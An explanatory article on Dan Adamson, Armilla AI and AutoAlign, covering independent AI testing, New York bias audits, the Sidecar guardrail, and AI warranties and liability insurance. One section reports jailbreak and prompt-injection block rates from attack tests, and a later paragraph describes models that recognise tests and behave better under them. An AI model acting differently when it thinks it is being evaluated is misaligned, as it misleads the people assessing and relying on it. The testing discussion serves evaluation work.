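# Dan Adamson and Armilla AI on testing, warranting and insuring AI

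## Dan Adamson's career and the companies he founded

Dan Adamson is a Toronto software entrepreneur and a co-founder of Armilla AI, which began by testing other firms' AI models and now insures businesses against losses when such models fail. He is associated with the ideas that a third party, neither the developer nor the user, should test an AI model and that someone should pay when it fails. He led Armilla until April 2024, when his co-founder Karthik Ramakrishnan replaced him as CEO. Adamson then took charge of AutoAlign, a small company that came out of Armilla and now makes AI assistants for factory workers and technicians.

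The idea of testing AI should be credited separately from the idea of warranting and insuring it. Adamson himself argued for testing in interviews from 2021 on. Ramakrishnan was the spokesman for Armilla's warranty and insurance when they reached the market, and he made most of the public statements about them.

### From health search to bank compliance

Adamson has a bachelor's degree from McGill and a master's from Berkeley, and his early work was on search engines. Gust's *Outside Intelligence Inc*, a start-up profile from when he ran OutsideIQ, lists earlier jobs as a software architect at Targetbase, Southwest Airlines and Medstory. Medstory, in Foster City, California, built a search engine for health information that sorted results into guides users could follow to narrow down a medical question. Most search engines of the time returned a plain list of pages. In February 2007, Microsoft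 (2007) announced that it would buy Medstory for an undisclosed price and that Medstory's employees would join its Health Solutions Group.

Alain Rappaport founded and ran Medstory; Adamson was its chief architect, according to Festival of Authors' short biography, *Dan Adamson*. Adamson's biographies usually mention this sale, which could lead readers to think the company was his. At Microsoft, he became technical lead of the health team for Bing, the company's search engine.

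Adamson founded OutsideIQ in Toronto in July 2009, according to Gust (Finovate's *OutsideIQ Acquired by Global Compliance Specialist, Exiger* gives 2010). The company, which then had ten employees, first pitched software that would pull the relevant facts out of masses of scattered data for almost any complicated business problem. It became known for a narrower product, DDIQ, which automated due diligence for banks.

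Before a bank opens an account for a company, its due diligence has to establish who owns the company, whether sanctions apply to the owners, and whether court records or news reports connect them with fraud or money laundering. The bank has to keep checking once the account is open. Analysts did much of this by hand, one search at a time. OutsideIQ's DDIQ searched the web and open corporate records and compiled a report on the person or company. A-Team Insight's *Alacra Adds OusideIQ Automated Due Diligence Reports to Compliance Platform* describes how OutsideIQ trained the software with financial crime investigators so that it would find material the way a human investigator does. The company claimed that DDIQ did several days' work in minutes.

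The reports also linked to their sources, which made them auditable. A bank could hardly have used them otherwise, because it answers to its regulator for the customers it accepts, whatever software it used to vet them. If an examiner asks two years later why the bank took on a trading company, the bank has to show what it knew and where it found it, and a low score from the program is not enough. The links also let analysts catch the program's mistakes, such as including the fraud conviction of someone else with the same name.

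HSBC admitted in 2012 that it had allowed drug cartels to launder hundreds of millions of dollars, and it had to accept court-appointed oversight. Being too cautious was also expensive for banks. Michael Beber, the chief executive of the compliance firm Exiger, complained in the firm's announcement (Exiger, 2017) that banks were giving up compliant customers along with noncompliant ones because they had no affordable way to tell them apart.

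Exiger began as the firm that led the oversight in the HSBC case. It had used OutsideIQ's software since 2014, and in April 2017 it bought the company, which by then had 40 employees. Solarina Ho of Reuters put the price at C$30 million (US$22.2 million), enough to make it one of the ten largest disclosed purchases of a venture-backed Canadian technology firm since 2014. The report, as carried by BNN Bloomberg, attributed the figure to one unnamed person who was not authorised to discuss the terms. Finovate also gave the C$30 million figure, but took it from another news outlet, so it probably isn't independent confirmation. The figure is plausible, but neither company confirmed it in announcing the sale.

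Adamson moved to Exiger as its global head of cognitive computing, a term then in fashion for software that imitates human research and judgement. In September 2018 he gave a talk at an event of the US insurance regulators' association. His slides, Exiger's *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2018), end with a few recommendations. They state that the old rules still apply to AI because AI "is math", and that "explainability should be a requirement", meaning that a company should be able to give the reasons for its system's decisions. They add that reproducibility, getting the same answer again from the same inputs, "may be" a requirement.

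Armilla's tests of AI models may continue an idea that appeared first in DDIQ's source links and then in these slides. This is an inference that only Adamson could settle, though I would be surprised if a biography left it out.

[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should be deleted. The paragraph continues from "Armilla's tests of AI models." as follows.]

That line is an inference, but a reasonable one, because a report with sources and a decision with reasons both give an outsider something to check. The 2018 recommendations contain nothing about outside testers, so that part of his thinking may have come later. Adamson came closer to explaining himself in an interview with Borthwick for *Startup aims to make it easier to deploy trustworthy and responsible AI* (2021). He recalled that before starting Armilla, "we saw things being done very badly, and we saw nothing done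 great". He did not connect the remark to OutsideIQ or to banks.

Adamson also co-founded PointChain, which trades as Confia. Confia (2021) said it provided banking and compliance services to the cannabis industry, whose firms many American banks would rather reject than vet.

### Armilla from 2020 to 2024

Adamson, Ramakrishnan and Rahm Hafiz founded Armilla in Toronto in 2020. Ramakrishnan came from Element AI, a Canadian AI company, and Hafiz had worked with Adamson at both OutsideIQ and Exiger. The company launched publicly in October 2021 with $1.5 million in funding and a platform that ran more than 50 automated tests on a customer's model. Armilla's launch announcement listed Adamson as CEO and Ramakrishnan as chief product officer.

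The best-known investor was Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and Turing Award winner, who cited a "growing need for independent validation" in the announcement. Spearhead, Two Small Fish Ventures and C2 Ventures also invested. Armilla later became a research partner of Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded and then directed. Bengio praised Armilla then too, but he had a financial stake in the company. The Californian start-up programme Y Combinator accepted Armilla into its winter 2022 group.

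In 2023 Armilla began to turn towards insurance. Its later history involves performance warranties, which are promises that a product will meet agreed measures, with a set remedy for the buyer if it falls short. For example, a software vendor might promise a travel agency that its chatbot will answer 95 per cent of questions correctly, and agree to refund the licence fee if it doesn't.

Liability insurance covers claims made by other people. If the chatbot invents a refund rule and a customer sues the agency, it pays the agency's legal costs and any damages. An insurer that doesn't want to carry all of that risk can pay a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers, to take on part of it. Lloyd's of London is a market of underwriters who accept risks in return for premiums. A Lloyd's coverholder is a firm authorized to issue policies on their behalf, but the underwriters carry the risk and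 pay the claims.

Armilla spent ten weeks in 2023 at Lloyd's Lab, the insurance market's programme for new ideas. There it designed a warranty for AI products and a liability policy, according to *Armilla AI* (Lloyd's). The warranty went on sale that September, backed by Swiss Re, Greenlight Re and Chaucer. Armilla launched the liability policy as a Lloyd's coverholder in April 2025 (Armilla, 2025), a year after Adamson stopped being CEO.

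Armilla funded its warranty business with a seed round that it closed in December 2023 and announced in February 2024. Mistral Venture Partners, a Canadian fund unrelated to the French AI company, led the round. Greenlight Re and Chaucer, two of the insurers behind the warranty, also invested in Armilla, which assessed the products.

Sources disagree about the currency of Armilla AI's $4.5 million seed round. Armilla AI (2024) wrote "$4.5M" without naming a currency. A notice by the law firm Torys, *Armilla AI C$4.5 million seeding funding* (2024), gave the amount in Canadian dollars, while Insurtech Insights' *Armilla AI Raises US$4.5 Million Seed Funding Round to Mitigate AI Risks* gave it in US dollars. The US figure is almost certainly right, because BetaKit's *Y Combinator and Yoshua Bengio-backed Armilla AI secures $6 million CAD* reported the sum as both C$6 million and US$4.5 million,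 which roughly match at the exchange rate of the time. Torys may have assumed that a Toronto company's dollar sign meant Canadian dollars.

### Who was CEO, and of what

The job titles from this period are confusing, mostly because two companies used the Armilla name. In June 2023, Jonathan Got (2023), in *Armilla AI launches AutoAlign product to help enterprises test generative AI*, named Adamson as co-founder and CEO of Armilla AI. Three months later, Armilla Assurance (2023) announced the warranty and named Ramakrishnan as its own co-founder and CEO. The Festival of Authors biography is consistent with this, listing Adamson as CEO of Armilla AI and a co-founder of Armilla Assurance.

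The distinction then disappeared from the company's own records. Another version of the warranty announcement (Armilla, 2023) omits the word "Assurance" and lists Ramakrishnan as CEO of "Armilla", at a time when Adamson headed Armilla AI. By February 2024 both the company and BetaKit were calling Ramakrishnan CEO of Armilla AI.

Two months later, BetaKit published *AutoAlign spins off from Armilla AI, launches firewall solution for LLMs*. It first reported that Adamson would stay on as CEO of Armilla, then corrected the story on 23 April, based on information from the company, to say that Ramakrishnan would replace him. In the corrected story, BetaKit described Ramakrishnan as chief product officer until that change, although it had called him CEO in February. The most likely explanation is that Ramakrishnan ran the warranty business from 2023, became the public face of the whole company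 as that business grew, and formally took over in April 2024. The April date has the best support because the company itself prompted the correction.

AutoAlign began in 2023 as an Armilla product for controlling generative AI. It later became a separate company so that one firm would not insure the models it also secured. Adamson became its interim CEO and Hafiz its chief technology officer. Adamson was also to continue working at Armilla, but Armilla AI's *About Armilla* no longer lists him among the team and gives Ramakrishnan as CEO. Some later accounts also omit Adamson from the founding. For example, Lawrence National Centre for Policy and Management's *Case Study* (2025), which introduces a business-school case about Armilla, credits the founding to Ramakrishnan alone.

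### AutoAlign since the split

AutoAlign's first product as a separate company was Sidecar, a firewall for large language models. Within a year the company had changed direction. In March 2025 AutoAlign, which then had ten employees, released a free browser extension, also called Sidecar, for checking facts in AI answers and on web pages. At the end of that month it presented Visor, an assistant that gives workers instructions through safety glasses or a mobile device, at the Hannover Messe industrial fair, according to Field Technologies Online's *AutoAlign Unveils 'Visor', The AI Assistant Revolutionizing Industrial Operations* (2025).

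Visor is now the main business. It gives technicians hands-free, step-by-step guidance as they repair or assemble machines, and uses cameras to check the quality of their work. The trade directory Source from Ontario lists Adamson as CEO and co-founder, without the "interim", and names BASF, Honda and the car-parts maker Toyotetsu among the clients. Venturelab's *AutoAlign* also mentions possible military uses, such as vehicle repair. AutoAlign AI's *Senior AI Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement from July, puts the company at fewer than 20 people and asks for experience in robotics and computer vision.

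The new products still include some checking of AI. In *Dan Adamson*, a b2match profile for the Hannover fair, AutoAlign describes a "Supervisor" that monitors AI-driven processes and corrects their errors as they happen. The same company supplies both the AI and the check on it, whereas at Armilla Adamson had promoted outside assessment.

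## Independent testing of AI models, and Adamson's case for it

Adamson promoted third-party assessment, in which outsiders test an AI system. It is one kind of AI assurance, which means checking a system against stated requirements and giving others evidence of the result. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model usually can't see how the vendor built it, and the vendor has an incentive to describe it favorably. An outside tester can run the model on data the vendor didn't choose and report the results to the bank. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, adds that outsiders can use different methods to check a developer's safety conclusions.

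### Adamson's views on testing and regulation

Adamson made most of his case in late 2021, when Armilla launched. In the company's announcement, he said AI governance was not failing, because "it doesn't even exist". This was an exaggeration, since Canada's Treasury Board had issued a directive on automated decisions in the federal government in 2019, and Adamson himself had told insurance regulators in his 2018 slides that the old rules still applied to AI.

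A month after the launch, Adamson told Borthwick that businesses should act while governments were still working out how to regulate. He wanted "a lot more disclosure" and more robust models, though he didn't say what companies should disclose or to whom. He also conceded that technology was only part of the solution.

Adamson was more specific about explainability. The European Union's data protection law has a provision on explaining automated decisions to the people they affect, and C-11, a Canadian privacy bill of the time, proposed one. Adamson wanted policymakers to understand that the "technology is there now". He was mostly right about the models Armilla tested then. A lender can work out that a short credit history lowered an applicant's score, and by roughly how much. His claim is much less true of the large language models that became popular a year later. Such a model can write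 a fluent reason for its answer, but that reason may have little to do with how it produced the answer.

By June 2023 Adamson was talking about these newer models. He told Got that companies were in an "arms race" and had to choose between releasing something "half-baked" and falling behind, and that Armilla was trying to offer a "middle way". Yoshua Bengio, one of Armilla's investors, had called that March for a six-month halt in AI development. Adamson's answer was milder, since it let companies keep releasing products with controls on them. A year later, in a press release from AutoAlign, he said that dealing with AI hazards "should not be left to model providers". In each case his company sold the remedy he proposed. That doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to look for support from people who weren't selling it.

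Adamson seems to have taken no prominent public position on Canada's AI bills, the EU AI Act or the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. His Festival of Authors biography mentions Armilla's work with standards bodies and regulators but doesn't name any. Cairns and Dawson (2024) signed Armilla's guide to the EU act, *Testing Times Ahead*, so its views shouldn't be credited to him.

The advice not to wait for governments before testing AI models has held up reasonably well in Canada, where the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act failed. A witness told Parliament that the act seemed unlikely to return, in testimony carried by openparliament.ca.

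### What happens in an Armilla assessment

An assessment starts with the model, some data and a description of the model's intended use. That use affects the rest of the assessment, because a résumé reader that is right nine times in ten may be good enough for a first sort but not for a final decision. Armilla and the customer also agree on which measures to use. Armilla AI's *Guarantee performance, accelerate sales* lists more than 100 risk factors and promises tests tailored to the customer's business, use and targets.

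Armilla calls its testing technology proprietary, so outsiders can't check exactly what it does. Tests of these kinds usually work as follows. Take a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay:

- For accuracy, the tester runs the model on old loans that it never saw in training and compares its predictions with what the borrowers did.
- For robustness, the tester changes details that shouldn't matter, such as the format of an address, and counts how often the decision flips.
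- For fairness, the tester compares approval rates across groups of applicants.
- For model drift, a loss of accuracy as real data come to differ from the training data, the tester compares recent applicants with those in the training data and measures accuracy again. A model trained while interest rates were low may misjudge borrowers after rates rise.

At the end the customer gets a report on the results and the weaknesses.

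The 2021 platform ran its roughly 50 tests automatically and repeatedly while a company was building and using a model. A component called FingerPrint identified the most sensitive and risky parts of a system, which the company could monitor once the model was in use. The platform also logged each test, problem and fix. Ramakrishnan said in the launch announcement that Armilla had found data that led to discrimination against new immigrants seeking credit, and models that priced home insurance higher for single women.

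These would be useful things to find. But the customer could run the platform on its own models, which is self-testing with bought tools. In 2021, Adamson argued mainly for more testing and disclosure. It was Bengio who stressed independence in that announcement.

Armilla later moved to assessments by its own specialists. Armilla AI's *Assess Risk* offers red-teaming, in which testers attack a model as a hostile user would, and a public seal for the customer to display. Armilla assesses the organisation as well as the model. Accend, which sells a risk-assessment system built on a language model, needed an independent audit to bid for a contract with a large financial technology firm. Armilla AI's *Accend's Business Risk Evaluation System* reports favourably on Accend's data governance, security, regular testing and monitoring.

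*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes five requirements for a good assessment. It should examine both process and outcomes, cover every stage of a system and the people involved, give assessors clear instructions, recommend concrete improvements, and have evidence that the method works. Armilla's approach appears to do well on process and recommendations, but it is weak on evidence. Armilla publishes testimonials from satisfied customers, which don't show whether the models it approved fail less often than other models.

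### Bias audits under New York's Local Law 144

To illustrate the fairness test, suppose a hiring program selects 60 of 200 applicants from one group and 40 of 200 from another. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.20/0.30 = 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US employment regulators use, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The program would have had to select 48 people from the second group to reach 0.8.

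New York City made this calculation compulsory with Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen job applicants or employees being considered for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The formula is in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). For tools that give scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

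The median is a poor guide for an employer that interviews only the top 5% of scorers. The same share of two groups could score above the median, giving a perfect ratio of 1, even if one group had nearly all the top scores.

The law sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet. In the city's own worked example, 3 of 12 Asian women scored above the median for "culture fit", compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, which gives a ratio of 0.33 between the two rates. An employer could publish that ratio and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws would still apply. These ratios are also unstable in small groups. One more Asian woman above the median would have raised the figure to 0.44.

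Armilla audited a company whose software matches job applications to job descriptions. Regulators had been questioning the vendor's fairness claims. According to Armilla AI's *Applicant Scoring Vendor* (2024), the data lacked gender and ethnicity, so Armilla inferred both from applicants' first names and surnames. It then compared outcomes across groups using the Local Law 144 method. Armilla reported that its assessment "convinced regulators" that the product complied with local laws. It gave no impact ratios and named neither the vendor nor the regulators.

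The city doesn't allow this use of inferred data. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance published ten months before Armilla's account, states that "imputed or inferred data cannot be used to conduct a bias audit". An auditor without enough real records may use other employers' records or test data. So the audit, as Armilla described it, would not have met the city's requirement, though it may still have satisfied some other regulator. The vendor's lawyer spoke of aligning "voluntarily" with the law, which fits the city's position that employers, not vendors, must have the audit done.

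There is still a reasonable case for inferring applicants' race or sex, since many don't state them and a rough check may be better than none. Gibson Dunn's *NYC's Artificial Intelligence Law* notes that the city's ban differs from other areas of law, and Cairns and Dawson expected that companies might need to fill in missing demographic data to comply with the EU act.

Wrong guesses tend to make a gap look smaller. In the example above, suppose the tester puts a quarter of each group in the other group at random. The first group now appears to have a selection rate of 27.5% and the second 22.5%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.82. The tool hasn't changed, but it now clears the four-fifths mark. An error rate of one in four is high for guessing sex from first names, but more plausible for race, since many Black and white Americans share surnames.

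Audits that follow the city's rules have gaps too. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits published under the law up to November 2024. In 53% of them at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, and 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants. In the unlikely worst case, where all the applicants with missing data belonged to whichever group was being checked, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If those applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%. More seriously, in some audits that used test data, the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random.

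The researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Employers have a lot of room to decide that the law doesn't cover them, because it applies only when a tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human's conclusion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. Enforcement may be getting stronger. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive city agency with more money and staff, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

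### Sidecar and the "inherent conflict"

A bias audit examines decisions that a tool has already made, whereas AutoAlign's Sidecar worked on a language model's answers before the user saw them. Adamson launched Sidecar in 2024, when AutoAlign left Armilla. Sidecar ran beside the model and compared each answer with rules that AutoAlign called alignment controls, which covered privacy, gender bias and invented facts, among other things. If an answer broke a rule, Sidecar could reject it and tell the model to correct it, according to BetaKit. An earlier version had only analysed the answers.

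Sidecar did not change the model itself, according to AIP Podcast's *Episode 53*, so a company could switch to a newer model and keep its rules. Adamson also showed VentureBeat how Sidecar could get a model to answer with references on a sensitive subject instead of refusing, using the example of technical documents about medical devices.

AutoAlign published results from testing its own product, Sidecar, with Garak, a program that runs known attacks against language models. GPT-4 alone blocked 88.8% of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and with Sidecar it blocked all of them. Its block rate for prompt injection, where an attacker slips instructions into text that the model reads, rose from 14.3% to 100%. Claude 3 Haiku's rate on the same attacks rose from 38.4% to 100%. AutoAlign used what its technology chief, Rahm Hafiz, called "highly tailored" controls,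 and a perfect score against known attacks is weak evidence that Sidecar would stop new ones. Adamson's reasoning about model providers also implies that someone other than AutoAlign should have done the testing.

Adamson told VentureBeat that there was an "inherent conflict" in protecting AI systems and then insuring them. He didn't say what harm this could cause. Suppose one firm sells a filter to a hospital and also insures the hospital's chatbot. To judge the risk, the firm has to assess its own filter, and a poor result could lose it the sale. If the chatbot then gives a patient dangerous advice, the same firm has to decide whether its filter was at fault. But a firm that pays for the chatbot's mistakes also has a good reason to build a filter that works, so I don't think the combination is obviously worse than the alternatives.

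A tester may be paid by the vendor whose model it tests. BABL AI audited a matching model made by Eightfold, and BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025) states that the fee "is unrelated to the decision rendered". That may well be true of a single audit, but the auditor is still under pressure because the vendor can take its next audit to an easier auditor. New York bars auditors who helped to build the tool, work for the vendor or the employer, or have a financial interest in either, but vendors still commission audits of their own tools. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that one auditor gave its clients pass marks, and they found no published audit in which it had failed anyone. Vendors may keep their failures private, but either way a buyer learns little from a pass.

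The other is an insurer that does its own testing and loses money when the tests are wrong, which gives it a better reason to be careful than a statement about independence would. Armilla AI has promised to refund the price of a product it tested if the product underperforms. Suppose, for illustration, that a tester earns a $20,000 fee whether its verdict is right or wrong. If it also guarantees $200,000 on a model with a one-in-five chance of failing, its expected payout is $40,000, twice its fee.

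The incentive is limited, though. Other insurers back Armilla's promise, so Armilla's own share of a loss may be small. The promise also covers only the agreed measures. If a hiring tool meets its accuracy target but rejects qualified older applicants, Armilla owes nothing to the buyer or the applicants.

I find Adamson's argument sound but narrower than it looks. The split took Sidecar out of Armilla, but some of the conflict of interest remains, because Armilla's specialists still help customers fix weaknesses and improve their models, and the results of its assessments feed into its own warranty and insurance.

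### Models that change after the test

A test result covers one version of a model and the uses the tester thought of. Vendors replace models often, and Cairns and Dawson warned in 2024 that changes in a new release could harm the business processes that depend on it. Yearly audits are too infrequent to test each new release. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell whether some New York tools had changed between their 2023 and 2024 audits, because the audits gave no version numbers.

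A model can be put to new uses after testing, even if the model itself stays the same. An assistant that only drafted emails when the tester saw it may be making payments six months later. In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stoica (2026) asks how anyone could predict what a system will do with a tool that didn't exist when the system was certified. He would keep testing before release as a baseline and add continuous independent assessment of how systems behave in use. He also chairs Arena, which evaluates AI models, so he too has a commercial interest here.

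A newer problem is that some models show signs of distinguishing tests from real use. Language models sometimes write during a test that they seem to be in one. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will get a better report than its behaviour in real use would justify. This hardly matters for a simple credit-scoring formula, but it could undermine an assessment of an AI agent, and repeating the same test wouldn't help. Checks during real use, like those Sidecar made, avoid part of the problem, unless the model learns to recognise them too.

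Some AI developers already let outside testers examine their models before release. If the developers also choose and pay these testers, the testers will face the same pressure as the auditors that vendors hire in New York.

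## How Armilla's warranty and liability policy work

Armilla's two products cover different losses from the same kind of failure. The warranty compensates a business that bought an AI system, and the liability policy pays when an outsider brings a claim against a business that built or used one.

### The performance warranty

Under its warranty, Armilla Guaranteed, Armilla tests a vendor's product before backing the vendor's promise about it. When it launched the warranty in September 2023, Armilla (2023) named one customer, BUDDI AI, whose software reads patients' charts and assigns the codes that hospitals use to bill health insurers. BUDDI AI promised hospitals that it would automatically code more than 70% of their charts each month at 95% accuracy.

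The promise needs both numbers because software could easily reach 95% accuracy by coding only the simplest charts and leaving the rest to staff, or code every chart if nobody counted the mistakes. The definition of "accuracy" also matters. If a chart has five codes and the software gets each one right 95% of the time, only about 77% of charts come out entirely correct. Armilla's announcement gives no definition, so a hospital would have to find one in its contract.

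The most detailed public terms are in the *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024) from One80 Intermediaries, an American insurance wholesaler that offered the product to brokers. The warranty lasted a year and could be renewed. The buyer of the model was the insured and could recover up to the model's cost for the year, with no deductible. The premium was 3% to 5% of the subscription. Armilla also charged a one-time fee of $10,000 to $20,000 to assess the model, regardless of how many customers bought it. One80 Intermediaries' *Brokers' Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds a limit of $1 million per contract and $3 million per model across all its buyers.

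A disappointed buyer first had to report the problem to the vendor and allow time for a fix. If that failed, the buyer gave Armilla the data needed to reproduce the bad results and access to the version of the model in use. Armilla, which had vouched for the product, then checked the claim and decided whether the product had failed.

The warranty paid nothing if the failure came from a cyber-attack, a deliberate attempt to fool the model, or an outage of the system hosting it. It also paid nothing if the vendor had changed the model in a way that altered its performance, or if the buyer had fed it data that were less complete or accurate than the data Armilla tested. These last two exclusions remove much of the coverage, because vendors update models often and messy data are a common reason models do worse in real use than in tests. A hospital whose model missed the 95% target because of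 badly scanned notes might therefore have no claim.

One80 Intermediaries also quote a clause under which Armilla is "only warranting the effectiveness and accuracy of the AI Verification Services", which means Armilla guaranteed its own test. There may be a legal reason for this. To keep regulators from treating an AI warranty as insurance, the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) advise companies to exclude chance events outside their control and to include the warranty's cost in the product's price. The 2024 terms do exclude fire, war and disease, but they set a separate "premium" for a "named insured" rather than including the cost in the product's price.

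Armilla now describes the warranty a little differently in *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance*. The vendor makes the promise in its own contract, and the insurance-backed warranty funds the remedy if the AI misses the agreed threshold. Such cover is older than Armilla. Dennis Bertram, who heads AI underwriting at the insurer Mosaic, told The Royal Gazette that Munich Re has offered it since 2018.

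The remedy can now be more than a refund. MKIII sells credit unions a model that predicts which borrowers will default, and in November 2025 Armilla (2025) announced a warranty that compensates "verified losses" if the model's accuracy drops below a set level. This could be worth far more than a refund, since a credit union might pay $100,000 a year for a model and lose $2 million on loans it should have refused. It could also lead to more disputes, because someone has to separate the losses caused by the model from those with other causes, such as a local factory closing. Armilla gave neither the accuracy threshold nor the maximum payment.

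It is also unclear who now carries the risk. According to Coverager's *Armilla AI Raises $4.5 million*, the three original backers, Swiss Re, Greenlight Re and Chaucer, were responsible for fulfilling the warranty. As of late 2026, Armilla's *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs* still lists all three, but the company's main warranty page lists only Chaucer and Greenlight Re. Armilla's *AI Coverage to Help Your Clients Adopt AI*, written for brokers, also omits Swiss Re. Swiss Re may have withdrawn without an announcement, or Armilla may not keep its website consistent. A buyer should check which insurer the contract names.

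### The liability policy

Chaucer (2025) announced the liability policy on 22 April 2025, eight days before Armilla did. It was for American businesses but covered claims from anywhere in the world. Insurance Journal's *Chaucer Launches Standalone TPL Cover for AI Underperformance* (2025) reported plans to sell it in the UK and the European Union. As of late 2026, Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* mentions brokers only in the United States and Canada.

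Companies that build or use AI buy the policy through one of these brokers. Chaucer initially led the underwriters, and AXIS Capital and Convex have since joined. The policy covers legal defence, settlements and damages when a hallucination (a false statement that a model presents as fact), model drift or another malfunction harms someone outside the company.

At launch, the policy paid for losses from an AI error only if the insurer judged that the AI had performed below initial expectations, according to Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a reprint of a Financial Times report. The company's example was a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. If customers asked that chatbot 20,000 questions a month, the number of wrong answers would rise from the expected 1,000 or so to about 3,000.

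The Air Canada chatbot case shows why this condition matters. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could travel first and apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the airline's website ruled out applying after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

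Armilla told the Financial Times that its policy would have covered Air Canada's loss if the chatbot had performed worse than expected. Nobody outside the airline can say whether it had, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot. If the chatbot had given every bereaved customer the same wrong answer since it went live, the airline would probably not have qualified for a payment, because the chatbot's accuracy would never have fallen. The airline would still have lost in the tribunal, which asked whether it had been careful.

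The trigger may have become easier to meet since then. In January, Armilla (2026) began calling the policy "all risks" cover. One scenario on its current product page closely resembles the Air Canada case, but with more customers. A retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy that the retailer doesn't offer, customers bring a class action, and the policy covers the settlement. There is no mention of a fall in accuracy. But in another scenario on the same page, an AI agent that places orders has to fall below an agreed "Model Metric" for the cover to apply, and Armilla's *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance* still ties most of the cover to "underperformance".

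Only the full wording could settle this, and Armilla doesn't seem to have published it or a list of the exclusions. Armilla warns that descriptions on its website don't change the actual policy. There is no public record of a paid claim under either product. This isn't very surprising for the liability policy, since it is less than two years old and lawsuits are slow. The warranty has been available for three years, though an insurer and a vendor would both have reasons to settle a refund quietly.

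The policy pays up to US$25 million in total per insured company and up to US$5 million per model, so a company that relies on one model can get at most US$5 million. It covers financial loss from model errors, claims over outputs, such as defamation, mistakes by AI agents, leaks of private data, damage to other people's property, and regulators' investigations. The list does not include bodily injury, but the January announcement added "traditional General Liability coverages", which normally include it, so whether the policy covers injury also depends on its wording.

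### One failure, two products

In an invented example, a hospital pays $200,000 a year for a tool that codes patients' charts, and the vendor has promised 95% accuracy. Accuracy falls to 88%. Health insurers reject many of the hospital's bills, and the hospital loses $1.5 million in revenue. The tool also records an operation that one patient never had. The patient gets a bill for $40,000, ends up with a damaged credit record and sues the hospital.

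The warranty would help with the hospital's own loss. Under the 2024 terms, the hospital tells the vendor, waits for a fix and then claims a refund of up to $200,000. That leaves $1.3 million of the loss uncovered, unless its warranty, like MKIII's, covers verified losses. If accuracy fell because the vendor installed a new version of the model, the hospital probably gets nothing.

If the hospital also has Armilla's liability policy, then once the insurer accepts that the tool underperformed, it pays the agreed legal costs of the patient's lawsuit and any settlement above the deductible. The policy doesn't cover the lost revenue, because nobody is suing the hospital for that.

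The vendor could also have a liability policy. The hospital's own policy doesn't cover the missing $1.3 million in revenue, but the hospital is an outsider to the vendor, so it could sue the vendor for the money, and the vendor's insurer might have to pay. Much would depend on the sales contract, since software vendors often cap what they owe their customers.

A real hospital might have trouble buying the policy. Armilla named healthcare as a priority sector in January 2026 and still lists it as covered on one page of its website, but leaves it out of the sectors on the main product page.

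### Setting a price without past claims

Insurers normally set prices using past claims. A car insurer knows how many similar drivers crashed last year and what the repairs cost. AI insurers have very little claims data. In *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*, Thaler quotes Ramakrishnan as saying that Armilla can instead examine a model and "project out the probability of that model failing". Ramakrishnan said that tests of hundreds of systems had shown Armilla how likely failure was in different uses and how expensive it was.

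An invented example shows how such a probability becomes a price. Armilla guarantees a $200,000 licence fee and estimates a 5% chance that it will have to refund all of it. The expected loss is 0.05 × $200,000 = $10,000. If 40% of the premium goes to costs and profit, the other 60% has to cover that $10,000, so the premium is $10,000 ÷ 0.6, or about $16,700.

If the true chance is 10%, the expected loss is $20,000, and the premium should have been about $33,300. At $16,700, the insurers lose about $3,300 per contract on average, before operating costs.

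The 3% to 5% premium in the 2024 term sheet allows a rough comparison with real prices. On a $200,000 subscription, it comes to $6,000 to $10,000. If 40% again went to costs and profit, the rest would cover a full refund in only 1.8% to 3% of cases. Armilla's tests and exclusions may have given it good reason to expect so few failures. The separate assessment fee would also have paid for some of its costs, and some failures might have led to less than a full refund.

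An insurer would need a long time to find out whether an estimate like this was wrong. With 20 such warranties, it would expect one failure a year if the annual chance of failure is 5% and two if it is 10%. If the chance is 10% and failures are independent, the insurer still has about a 39% chance of seeing one failure or none in a year and concluding that its prices are fine.

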